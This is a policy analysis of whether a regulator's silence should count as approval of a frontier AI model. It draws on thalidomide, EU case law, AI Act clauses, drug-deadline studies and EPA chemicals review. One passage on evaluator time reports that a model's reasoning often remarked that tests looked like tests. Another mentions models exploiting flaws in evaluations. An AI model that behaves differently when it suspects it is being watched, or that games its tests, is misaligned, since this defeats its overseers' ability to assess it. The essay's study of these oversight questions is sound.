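Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence was poor. Many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies, and Merrell had not shown how the body absorbed the drug or what effects long-term use had. Shortly before the 60 days ran out, she wrote to the company that its application was incomplete, which meant it could not take effect. When Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and she again found the file inadequate.

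This happened repeatedly. Merrell's representatives phoned, visited, and complained to Kelsey's superiors. In February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet after taking the drug for a long time, and she asked Merrell about it. By May she was also asking for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy, since a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might well harm a fetus.

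In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe malformations in newborns. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. The number of affected children worldwide is often estimated at around 10,000.

Kelsey was able to keep thalidomide off the market for longer than a formal postponement would have allowed, because the law let her restart the clock whenever a new submission was still inadequate. The 180 days under a formal postponement would have run out in March 1961, eight months before the German withdrawal, and the FDA would then have had to refuse the drug on the evidence it had or let the application take effect.

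The 1938 rule did not release thalidomide, though the case is often used to argue against default-grant rules. The result depended on a careful reviewer who never missed a deadline and could stand up to pressure. With a less persistent reviewer, the drug could have gone on sale without anyone at the FDA approving it. By restarting the clock in the same way, a reviewer could also have held back a safe drug for years without issuing a formal refusal that the company could challenge.

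The 1938 Act also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research without telling the FDA. Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, many of whom did little actual research. The FDA later identified 17 American children with malformations linked to the drug, some of whose mothers had taken tablets from abroad. If an approval rule covered only M's public launch, selected partners could likewise get early access without approval.

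The scandal helped to pass the amendments of October 1962, after which an application no longer took effect automatically. The FDA had 180 days to approve it or offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved, unless the two sides agreed on a longer period. If the agency missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The amendments also strengthened the FDA's control over trials, and later rules added the 30-day wait before a trial may begin.

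After this change in 1962, a slow review no longer risked exposing patients to a bad drug, but it could keep a good one from them. Companies complained about long reviews, and the review goals set in 1992 were partly a response. Congress made a similar change to American chemicals law in 2016, requiring the regulator to make a finding on each new substance before it could go on the market.

### When the law requires an actual assessment

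The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2001) is the main European ruling on whether a government can meet a duty to examine something by letting a deadline pass. It concerned five environmental directives. Four of them, on waste, dangerous substances in water, groundwater, and air pollution from industrial plants, required states to authorise certain activities before they began. The fifth required states to assess the environmental effects of large projects before consenting to them.

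The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia combined two rules on regulators' silence. If the first authority failed to decide on an application, the law treated this as a refusal. If the authority at the next level also failed to decide, the law treated the application as granted, so a polluting activity could receive a permit without either authority having made a decision.

The Flemish government defended the system in letters to the Commission, saying that few permits arose this way and that the rule applied only in a limited field. It also argued that officials knew what would happen if they missed a deadline, so they made sure to examine every application thoroughly. In court, Belgium did not dispute the breach and said only that both regions were preparing new rules.

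The court held that tacit authorisation was incompatible with all five directives because national authorities had to examine each application individually. It built on two 1991 rulings on the groundwater directive. In a case against Italy, it had rejected tacit authorisation. In a case against Germany, it had held that each investigation must end in an express measure, either a prohibition or an authorisation. On that wording, treating silence as a refusal would not satisfy the groundwater directive either.

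The Flemish argument has some force, since officials may well have studied a file that they then failed to decide on. But a deemed grant is no evidence that they did, and it leaves no reasons that a neighbour or a court could check. *Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming* reports a related point from Margot Wallström, then the EU's environment commissioner, who said that people could expect activities affecting them to receive "proper and express consideration".

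In July 2003, two years after the judgment, the Commission formally warned Belgium that it had still not fully complied, according to Agence Europe (2003).

These rulings interpret directives that required a prior authorisation or assessment. The EU legislature can still treat a regulator's silence as approval in other laws, as it did in the Services Directive. If a future EU law required an assessment of every frontier model before release, a member state probably could not add its own deemed-approval rule. The EU legislature would have to include one in the law.

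### The silence clauses of the EU AI Act

The AI Act already gives silence a legal effect in at least four clauses. Three concern particular AI systems, and the fourth concerns the organisations that check them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

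| Clause | Whose silence counts | After how long | Result, and whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60: testing a high-risk system in real conditions | The market surveillance authority of the state where the test will take place | 30 days | The test may begin, which favours the provider, unless national law has no tacit approval |
| Article 46: emergency permission for a high-risk system | The Commission and all the other member states | 15 calendar days | The permission counts as justified, which favours the state that gave it and the system's provider |
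| Article 79: a state's restriction on a risky system | The Commission and the authorities of the other member states | Three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice | The restriction counts as justified, which favours the restricting state over the company |
| Article 30: appointment of a notified body | The Commission and the other member states | Two weeks with an accreditation certificate, two months without | The body may start work, which favours the body and the state that appointed it |

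Article 60 is the only one of these clauses that gives a company permission if the authority it applied to does not answer. A provider that wants to test a high-risk AI system on real people before launch submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both the plan and the test count as approved. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products.

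But the clause applies only where national law allows tacit approval. In other states, the provider must wait for express authorisation. A company that wants to test the same recruitment tool in two member states could therefore start on day 31 in one and still be waiting in the other.

Other safeguards limit this approval by silence. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Even after the deadline has passed, the authority can inspect the test without warning, and can suspend or end it after a serious incident or if the provider breaks the conditions.

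The 2026 amendments took a more cautious approach to AI in products such as cars and aircraft. A new Article 60a lets states set up their own frameworks for testing these systems in real conditions. It requires the provider and the authority to agree on a testing plan, and it leaves out the clause that treats 30 days of silence from the authority as approval.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system onto its own territory before this check is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must itself conclude that the system meets the requirements, and it must inform the Commission and the other states. The permission comes from the authority's express decision, so silence only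 ends the period for objections. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified, and the state must withdraw it if it was not.

Under Article 79, a national restriction on an AI system stands if no one objects in time. A national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act first orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority can restrict the system on its own market and notify the others. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects in time, the restriction counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure suitable restrictions in their own markets. The company keeps its right to be heard. If another authority objects or the Commission thinks the measure unlawful, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide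 whether the measure is justified, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

A state that ignores a notice under Article 46 may therefore leave a dangerous system in use in another country, while one that ignores a notice under Article 79 may help keep a useful system out of the whole Union. The drafters allowed far more time to object to a restriction than to an emergency permission, which makes some sense because an emergency permission is temporary and applies in one state.

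Article 30 covers notified bodies, the organisations that a state appoints to carry out conformity assessments. The national authority checks a body's competence and notifies the Commission and the other states. The body may begin work only if nobody objects during the objection period. Its certificates can support sales across the EU, so another state that stays silent for two weeks may end up depending on assessors it has never examined, although the Commission can investigate their competence later.

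None of the four clauses approves a frontier model. They apply to AI systems with particular uses or to the bodies that assess those systems. The duties of developers of general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, which has no approval step. If a company built a recruitment tool on M, the regulator's silence under Article 60 could permit a test of that tool, but it would not affect whether M itself may be released.

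The chapter on general-purpose models does leave one case of silence unresolved. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, and no consequence if it never does. The safer reading is that the stricter duties apply in the meantime, because Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk as soon as it meets the condition.

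Article 75 of the amended Act comes closer to central clearance. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office now supervises that system, with some exceptions. If the system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must entrust it to notified bodies. This will mostly apply to biometric systems, since providers assess most other listed uses themselves. The article sets no deadline for the assessment and gives silence no legal effect, so the developer has to wait for the result.

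## How deadlines and default grants affect the thoroughness of review

Suppose the regulator in State B has 90 days to decide on model M. The deadline influences when its staff finish their work, and the rule on silence determines what happens to M if they don't finish in time. A country can set a deadline without counting silence as permission. The United States, for example, has deadlines for reviewing new drugs, but a drug isn't automatically approved when the regulator misses one.

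The best available research on how time pressure affects a safety regulator is about drug review deadlines. It can't show the effect of default grants, which allow a product onto the market if the regulator doesn't respond in time, because drugs have needed the FDA's explicit approval since 1962. The closest evidence on default grants comes from American chemicals law and is much weaker.

### Approvals that bunch at the deadline

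If the FDA missed its 1992 review goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in company fees that paid for its reviewers. A drug that had already passed its deadline could no longer help the agency meet the goals, so the agency had less reason to hurry its review.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether this changed the timing of decisions. They studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the hazard of approval for each month of review, which is the chance that a drug still waiting at the start of the month is approved during it. They allowed for the size of the FDA's drug staff and for differences among the 50 largest companies.

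Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the monthly chance of approval had dropped to roughly a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, the chance of approval in the sixth month had been low.

The deadline for standard drugs was originally 12 months, and 10 after 1997. The peak moved with it, from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. The fall after the deadline was less clear in the later period. The hazard in the tenth month was about twice that in the eleventh, but the difference was not statistically significant.

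Bunching of approvals just before a deadline could be harmless, because most people finish work close to when it is due. A reviewer who approves a drug in the tenth month may have used all ten months well.

### Warnings and withdrawals after near-deadline approvals

Carpenter had already studied the safety of these drugs with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later had a severe safety problem. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the strongest warning a US drug label can carry. Such problems affected 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

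The FDA challenged the data, and Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, his corrected figures were 15% for the 88 approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He put the raw data online with a 151-page memo.

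The correction did not change the conclusion, but it cut the ratio to three, from nearly five. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially. The critics included Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, who later co-wrote a 2017 study of what predicts such warnings and withdrawals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite both his letter and that study as evidence against the robustness of the original finding.

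The 2012 article used a larger sample and more outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues identified which of 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards were approved in the two months before the deadline. They then compared the drugs' later safety events, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease and how many earlier approvals the company had.

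| Later event | Drugs in the analysis | Near-deadline approvals compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 337 | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 337 | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

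The ranges are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. They are very wide, especially for withdrawals, which are rare. It is reasonable to conclude that drugs approved near the deadline had more problems afterwards, but the figure of seven is too imprecise to base a policy on.

Deadlines may rush the end of a drug review, when the FDA settles the label, including doses and warnings, and consults outside experts on difficult cases. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before deadlines were introduced. Drugs approved near their deadlines seemed less likely to go before a committee than other drugs of the same period, but the difference was significant in only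 one of two models.

Skipping a committee probably matters. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises research in which the FDA's decisions closely followed its committees' recommendations, and when the two differed, the FDA was usually more cautious. Committees also publicise a drug's risks to doctors, so a shorter consultation could lead to more harm even if the FDA approves the same drugs.

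### Whether the late drugs were simply harder

The deadline may not be the cause, because drugs were not randomly assigned to be approved near it. Regulators may approve the easy drugs quickly and still be reviewing the troublesome ones when time runs out, and those drugs would have more safety problems however long the review lasted.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times, and the association remained. But they acknowledge that matching only accounts for characteristics researchers can measure.

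The timing of the approvals gives some indication of whether difficulty alone explains the results. Under the ten-month deadline, no standard drug won approval in the eighth month, and few seem to have done so earlier. The comparison group must therefore have consisted largely of drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably not the easy ones. If difficulty explained everything, they should have done at least as badly as the drugs approved at the deadline. But a drug approved late has often gone back to the company for more data, so it may have been safer because the evidence was better. That would still support giving reviewers more time on hard cases, but it would not show that they had been careless at the deadline.

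A later study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues used a different sample, the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Healio (2017) reports that 23.6% of them were near-deadline approvals. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the products had at least one safety event. According to the abstract reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, most of the 123 events were boxed warnings or public safety communications, and three were withdrawals.

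Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of safety events, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 3.1. That is smaller than Carpenter's ratios but points the same way. Two other results help to interpret it:

- Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had *fewer* events, at about half the rate of the rest.
- Products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate.

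So a short review was not dangerous in itself. Reviewers may finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and problems may arise when they must decide on a difficult application by a fixed date. The result for accelerated approval concerns how much evidence a company must supply, not how long officials have to read it.

### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Reviewers also hurry when no rule requires them to. Cohen and colleagues collected drug approvals from the United States, the EU and several of its members, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice the average of the other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

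The FDA's financial year ends in September, and formal review periods differ from country to country, so neither explains a peak in December. Increases before national holidays make the pattern more convincing. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before Lunar New Year, but those in the United States and Europe did not. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

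Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, both in the United States and in the EU. With the strictest controls, the European result is still clearly statistically significant, but the American result narrowly misses the usual threshold. The difference was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. In the United States, when that share was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports.

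Cohen and colleagues checked two other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target than other drugs, which is evidence against the idea that regulators save up complicated drugs for the end of the year. They also found that drugs whose application date should have led to a December decision had no more adverse reports than others, as one would expect if companies were not getting riskier drugs through by aiming for a lenient December review.

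The study's main weakness is its use of adverse reports to measure harm. The number of reports depends on how many people take a drug and on who chooses to report, so a safe, popular drug can have more reports than a dangerous one that few people use. Cohen and colleagues could adjust for market size in the American data but not in the European data.

This also makes their estimate of deaths very rough. The low figure comes from the following steps:

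1. About 77 drugs win approval each December in the United States and the EU together.
2. A drug approved in another month has about 1,200 adverse reports on average, and 20% more would be 240.
3. This gives about 18,500 extra reports for each year's December drugs.
4. In the American data about 7.6% of reports involve a death, so the extra reports would include about 1,400 deaths.

Under other assumptions, the figure is as high as 9,000. But a report records only a suspicion, and many of the patients were already seriously ill. The estimate also attributes the whole excess to haste.

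Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies, though they don't claim that either is ideal. A regulator could cap approvals in a month at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could hold back approvals made just before a break and review them again in January.

### What faster review gave patients

A drug that arrives earlier can save people who would otherwise have died waiting, and studies that count only safety problems miss this benefit. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of the 1992 law and its renewal. They used sales figures to estimate the value of faster access, which they found was equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life years.

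The estimate of harm assumes that the law caused every safety withdrawal of a drug submitted under the new system, and that no patient benefited from those drugs. Even under these assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 life years. Subtracting that loss from the lowest estimate of the benefit still leaves a net gain of 84,000 life years.

This is a strong argument against treating every extra warning as proof that deadlines were a mistake. But the benefits were estimated with an economic model of what people paid for drugs, and the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a bad label. The law also introduced fees that paid for more reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Some of the gain would presumably have come from the extra staff alone.

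Studies disagree on whether faster drug reviews are linked to more harm. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no association between the length of a review and adverse events after controlling for other factors. They note that many serious side effects are too rare to appear in trials before approval, so a longer review would not reveal them, and they recommend putting more effort into monitoring drugs on the market. Mary Olson of Tulane University found that faster reviews were associated with more serious reactions, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from AHRQ, a US health research agency. She also thought the risk had to be weighed against a drug's benefits.

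*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. This is weak evidence about deadlines, because drugs and methods of detecting side effects also changed over those years.

Grabowski and Wang's result is compatible with Carpenter's because they looked at how long a review took, while he looked at whether it ended just before a deadline. A regulator could shorten its reviews on average without more harm and still make poor decisions in the last few weeks of difficult reviews. The life years in Philipson's study and the warnings in Carpenter's can both be real, and together they suggest that a deadline for ordinary cases should be extendable for hard ones.

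### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The agency could extend this period to 180 days. If it did nothing in that time, the company could start production. This waiting period stayed in force for 40 years.

Companies did not have to test a chemical before notifying EPA of it, and in 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety tests. EPA's scientists therefore predicted a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure. Of some 32,000 chemicals that companies had notified EPA of since 1979, about 3,500, or 11%, had led to some action to reduce risk, counting notices that companies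 withdrew.

EPA staff also screened the other 89%. In the first few weeks, they dropped most notices from further review because they saw no serious concern, so the agency's silence was usually deliberate. However, the agency did not have to record a finding that a chemical was safe, so an outsider could not tell whether a chemical had passed the screening or the agency knew too little about it to act.

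Congress changed the rule in June 2016. EPA must now make one of several findings about every new chemical, for example that it is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, or that there is too little information to judge. If there is too little information, the agency must issue an order that restricts the chemical while the information is missing. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, it must normally refund the company's fee, but it must still make a finding, and the company can't begin production until it does.

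Reviews became much slower. The new law applied at once to notices already under review, and the number waiting rose within months from the usual 300 or so to about 600. The GAO reported in 2023 that, from 2017 to 2022, EPA had completed fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days, so the threat of a refund evidently did little to speed them up.

The agency also restricted a far larger share of the chemicals it decided on, a majority in the first years. That looks like strong evidence that a default grant leads to lax review, but several other things changed along with it:

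- EPA had to consider uses that were reasonably foreseeable as well as those the company intended.
- It could no longer take costs into account when judging whether a risk was unreasonable.
- Lack of information now led to an order, whereas before 2016 the agency had to make a case for intervening.
- The law also gave EPA a large new programme of work on chemicals already in use, which competed for the same scientists.

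The share of chemicals restricted also changed over time. From 2018, officials cleared many more chemicals without an order and relied on separate rules about future uses. In 2021, new leadership returned to issuing more orders. The statute did not change during this period, so the people running the agency clearly had a large influence on the result.

A smaller part of the programme kept its default grant for longer. Chemicals made in low volumes could go through a 30-day review, after which a company could start production if EPA had not objected. EPA ended this default with a rule that took effect in January 2025, so it had run both systems side by side for more than eight years. Comparing them would still not be fair, because low-volume chemicals expose fewer people and the agency had reason to review them less closely.

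More importantly, nobody has a good measure of the harm that new chemicals did under either rule. Chemicals have no equivalent of the black-box warning that researchers could count. An illness caused by a solvent may appear decades later in workers who handled many other substances. The 2016 change therefore shows that requiring a finding leads to longer waits and probably to more restrictions, but not how many of those restrictions prevented harm.

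### Mergers, drug trials and tacit approval in Europe

American merger control suggests that when work piles up, a waiting period can end before the review does. Companies notified 1,637 deals in the financial year 2020 and 3,520 in 2021. The agencies' in-depth requests for information rose only from 48 to 65, so the share of deals that got one fell from about 3% to about 2%. The additional deals may have been less worrying on average, but in August 2021 the Federal Trade Commission said that it could not keep up. It started sending letters to tell some companies that its investigation was still open although the waiting period had ended, and that they would close the deal at their own risk.

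A letter like that is useful only if the regulator can undo what happens next, so it would do little about published weights.

Default approval works better for American drug trials, which can begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency puts them on hold. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, both then at the FDA, found that it had put about 9% of the applications it received in 2013 on hold, so officials were clearly reading the files. But an early trial usually exposes only a few dozen volunteers, under medical supervision, so a missed problem does limited damage, and the FDA can step in later.

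European countries have the most experience of deemed approval, but most of the scholarship on it is legal and barely covers how carefully officials read applications. In France, a 2013 law made it the general rule that two months of silence from a public authority counted as acceptance, where it had previously counted as refusal. So many exceptions followed that acceptance applied to only about a third of procedures. Such exceptions would complicate research on how carefully officials review applications, because if governments keep deemed approval for low-risk matters, its record will look good whether or not it makes officials careless.

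There is therefore still no test of Flanders's claim to the Commission that officials examine files more thoroughly when they know silence means approval. There is some reason to believe it, since officials may watch deadlines more closely if missing one means the application is approved automatically. But this mainly prevents missed deadlines, and the drug studies suggest that a decision made on time can still be rushed.

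### How long evaluators get with an AI model

Published accounts describe testing by outsiders that lasted days or weeks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its models. Testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months, and one person who took part told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

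METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release. It called this a relatively short time and said it had tested the model only with simple supporting software. More work on the setup would probably have improved the model's performance. This is a serious limit for a safety test, because criminals may have months to find what the evaluators missed.

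Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6, receiving an early version less than two weeks before its launch in February 2026. According to Anthropic's report on the model, preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model's written reasoning often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

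These cases are too few to establish what is normal, and evaluators may be more likely to mention how much time they had when it was short. The cases do show that an access window can close before an evaluator has reached a conclusion, but not how much time would have been enough.

Some of the work in a review doesn't go faster when a regulator buys more computers. Suppose evaluators give M 100 long tasks and let it attempt each one five times. The 500 attempts can run at the same time and might finish in two days. People then have to check the records to see whether M completed the task or exploited a flaw in the test and, if it failed, whether it lacked the skill or a tool broke. At an hour per record, this takes 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for a team of five. In a 30-day window, such as the one in the US executive order, the team would have about a week and a half left to fix the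 broken tests, try better tools and write up the findings.

Longer tasks produce longer records, so reading them takes more time as models improve, unless evaluators trust other AI systems to do it. Experiments with human participants are slower still. To find out whether M helps novices do laboratory work, researchers have to recruit two groups, give one access to M and let both work for weeks. A 90-day review might leave time for one such experiment, but not for a second to resolve an ambiguous result.

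Before M exists, evaluators can write the tasks, measure how long skilled people need for them and agree on what counts as success. The length of the review window is therefore a poor guide to thoroughness on its own. Thirty days might be enough for a well-prepared team with full access to run one kind of test, while 90 days could be too short for a regulator that first has to hire people.

### From drug reviews to model M

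Bunching is the finding most likely to apply to AI regulators. It appears in countries with different drug laws, and Cohen and colleagues list similar surges in patent offices, courts and government spending. An AI regulator's decisions would probably bunch under any rule on silence, so B might do well to stagger its deadlines rather than let several fall in the same week of December. That could be difficult if developers race to launch at the same time.

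Late decisions are probably linked to later problems for AI models as they are for drugs, but the size of the effect will not be the same. The FDA's reviewers read the results of years-long trials that ended before the review clock started. M's evaluators would run many of their experiments during the review, so a deadline would limit the evidence they could gather as well as their time to think about it. This suggests a larger effect than for drugs. On the other hand, the developer of a hosted model can change a safeguard within days, while getting thousands of doctors to notice a new drug label takes much longer.

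The FDA could also learn from mistakes that surfaced years after approval, but B could not wait that long. In the study by Downing and colleagues, among products that had a safety event, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. By then M would be several generations out of date. B would need quicker signals, such as bypassed safeguards in the first three months after release, and would have to record them from the first model it reviews.

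The estimate of life years saved applies least well to AI. A patient with no other treatment loses a great deal when a drug is late, but someone waiting a month for M can usually use another model in the meantime, although people who defend computer systems may need M sooner. Nobody has measured how much harm such delays cause in AI.

Chemicals law shows the risk of abolishing a default grant without adding staff. EPA had to make a finding on every notice while taking on a large new programme, and it missed most of its deadlines for years. If B required an express decision on every frontier model but had only a handful of evaluators, developers would face similar delays and would have a strong argument for bringing the default grant back.

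## Whether silence should count as approval for a frontier model

Treating silence as approval would spare AI developers a queue like the one that built up at the EPA after 2016. Model M could go on sale in State B on day 91 even if B's regulator had not responded, but some models approved this way would turn out to be dangerous. How bad this tradeoff is depends on how developers release their models, how many reviewers B employs and what the regulator must show to refuse approval.

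### What a default grant would prevent

A regulator that can miss deadlines without consequence can keep a model off the market without ever refusing it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro points out that developers often work in cycles of months, while the US aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A model that waited even one year would have lost most of its value. Castro opposes any approval requirement, but treating silence as approval would partly meet his objection.

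Deemed refusal would also end the uncertainty, since the developer could appeal on day 91. But a six-month appeal might outlast the model's commercial life. An appeal works tolerably for someone who wants to build a house but much less well for an AI developer, so approval by default has an advantage here.

Officials can also use delay to pressure a developer. If they leave an application undecided, a court has no decision to examine. Castro thinks a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's releases. If silence counts as approval, an official has to sign a refusal before the deadline to block the model.

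Counting silence as approval does little to prevent favours, because an official who wants to help a developer with a dangerous model only has to do nothing, and nobody's name appears on the approval. Informal requests to delay a release would also continue. For example, OpenAI held back the broad release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days although no law required it to.

In the United States, the Constitution also bears on whether silence should count as approval. Castro compares AI models to publishing and speech, which the government generally can't subject to prior approval. The Supreme Court has set conditions where it has allowed such approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it held that the censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must bear the burden of proof. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. If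 judges treated it as speech, a rule that turned silence into refusal would be very hard to defend. A law about what a model can do in a laboratory or a computer network would be easier to defend than one about the content it produces.

Finally, treating silence as approval might force governments to pay for reviewers, because ministers would risk blame if an unexamined model did harm. They may not care about an understaffed regulator when silence means refusal, since the delays then fall on developers and their customers. But a fee would raise the money more directly, as it did for American drug reviews without any default approval. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For a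 company at the second threshold, a $10 million review fee would be 1% of its AI research budget.

### What a default grant would let through

Approval by silence is hardest to defend for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them. Hosted models can be switched off, but they can do lasting damage first, for instance by helping an attacker steal hospital records, so limiting the rule to them would only partly solve the problem.

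The developer also knows far more about M than B does. If the clock runs while B struggles with a confusing file, the developer benefits from the confusion. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Outside evaluators also face limits. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to an article that Freedom Bunker (2026) reposted.

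The usual answer is to start the review period only when the application is complete and to cancel any approval obtained by withholding evidence. To keep B from stalling by repeatedly finding something missing, the law could require a published list of the documents needed and set a deadline for pointing out gaps, as the EU does for changes to clinical trials.

Releases also come in clusters. Between mid-October and 18 November 2026, Google released four Gemini 4 models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the same article. If one team had received all seven together, it would have had just over four days for each in a 30-day period. Some of the work would overlap, since models from one company often share a design, but probably not enough to make up for the shortage of time.

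Developers know months in advance roughly when a training run will end, so B could ask them to book a review slot and start the clock when the slot opens. This would bring the queue back, but at least the queue would be visible and its order known, making it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another.

Silent approval also leaves no reasons for B's courts, or people in C, to examine, which was also a weakness of the Belgian permits. B could reduce this problem by publishing a list of the tests it had completed by the deadline, even if it made no decision. Silent approval should not give the developer legal protection. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of care even when they comply with AI rules. The case for liability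 seems even stronger when nobody has checked whether they complied.

Much of the disagreement over default approval depends on the grounds for refusal. If a regulator may refuse a model because the evidence is incomplete, default approval is fairly mild, because a worried reviewer can prevent it by sending a letter before the deadline, as Frances Kelsey did repeatedly with thalidomide. If the regulator may refuse only after finding a hazard, any review still unfinished at the deadline ends in approval.

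### An example with numbers

Suppose B may refuse a model only if its reviewers have found a disqualifying hazard, and that five of every 100 models have one. A full team has a 50% chance of finding it within 30 days, and the rate of discovery stays constant, so the chance of still having missed it after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/30). The tests never flag a safe model as hazardous. These figures are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the problem are related.

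| Review period before silence approves the model | Chance of missing the hazard | False approvals per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 2.5 |
| 45 days | 35% | 1.8 |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| 30 days, with three models sharing one team | 79% | 4.0 |

In the last row, each model gets the equivalent of ten days' work from a full team. The regulator meets its 30-day deadline but lets through four of the five hazardous models.

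Suppose instead that silence after 30 days means refusal. Nobody has found anything wrong with the 95 safe models, but the team is not yet willing to approve them, so they count as refused. The 2.5 hazardous models whose problems remain hidden also count as refused. The team keeps working and approves each model after 90 days if it has still found nothing.

The rule cuts false approvals from 2.5 to 0.6 but delays each of 95 safe models by 60 days. That is 5,700 days of delay in total, or about 3,000 for each false approval prevented. If three models share one team, the team does best to review them one at a time, finishing on days 90, 180 and 270. The safe models are then delayed by 150 days on average, or 14,250 days in total, even if the team finishes each group of three before the next arrives. Two more teams would bring the total back to 5,700 days.

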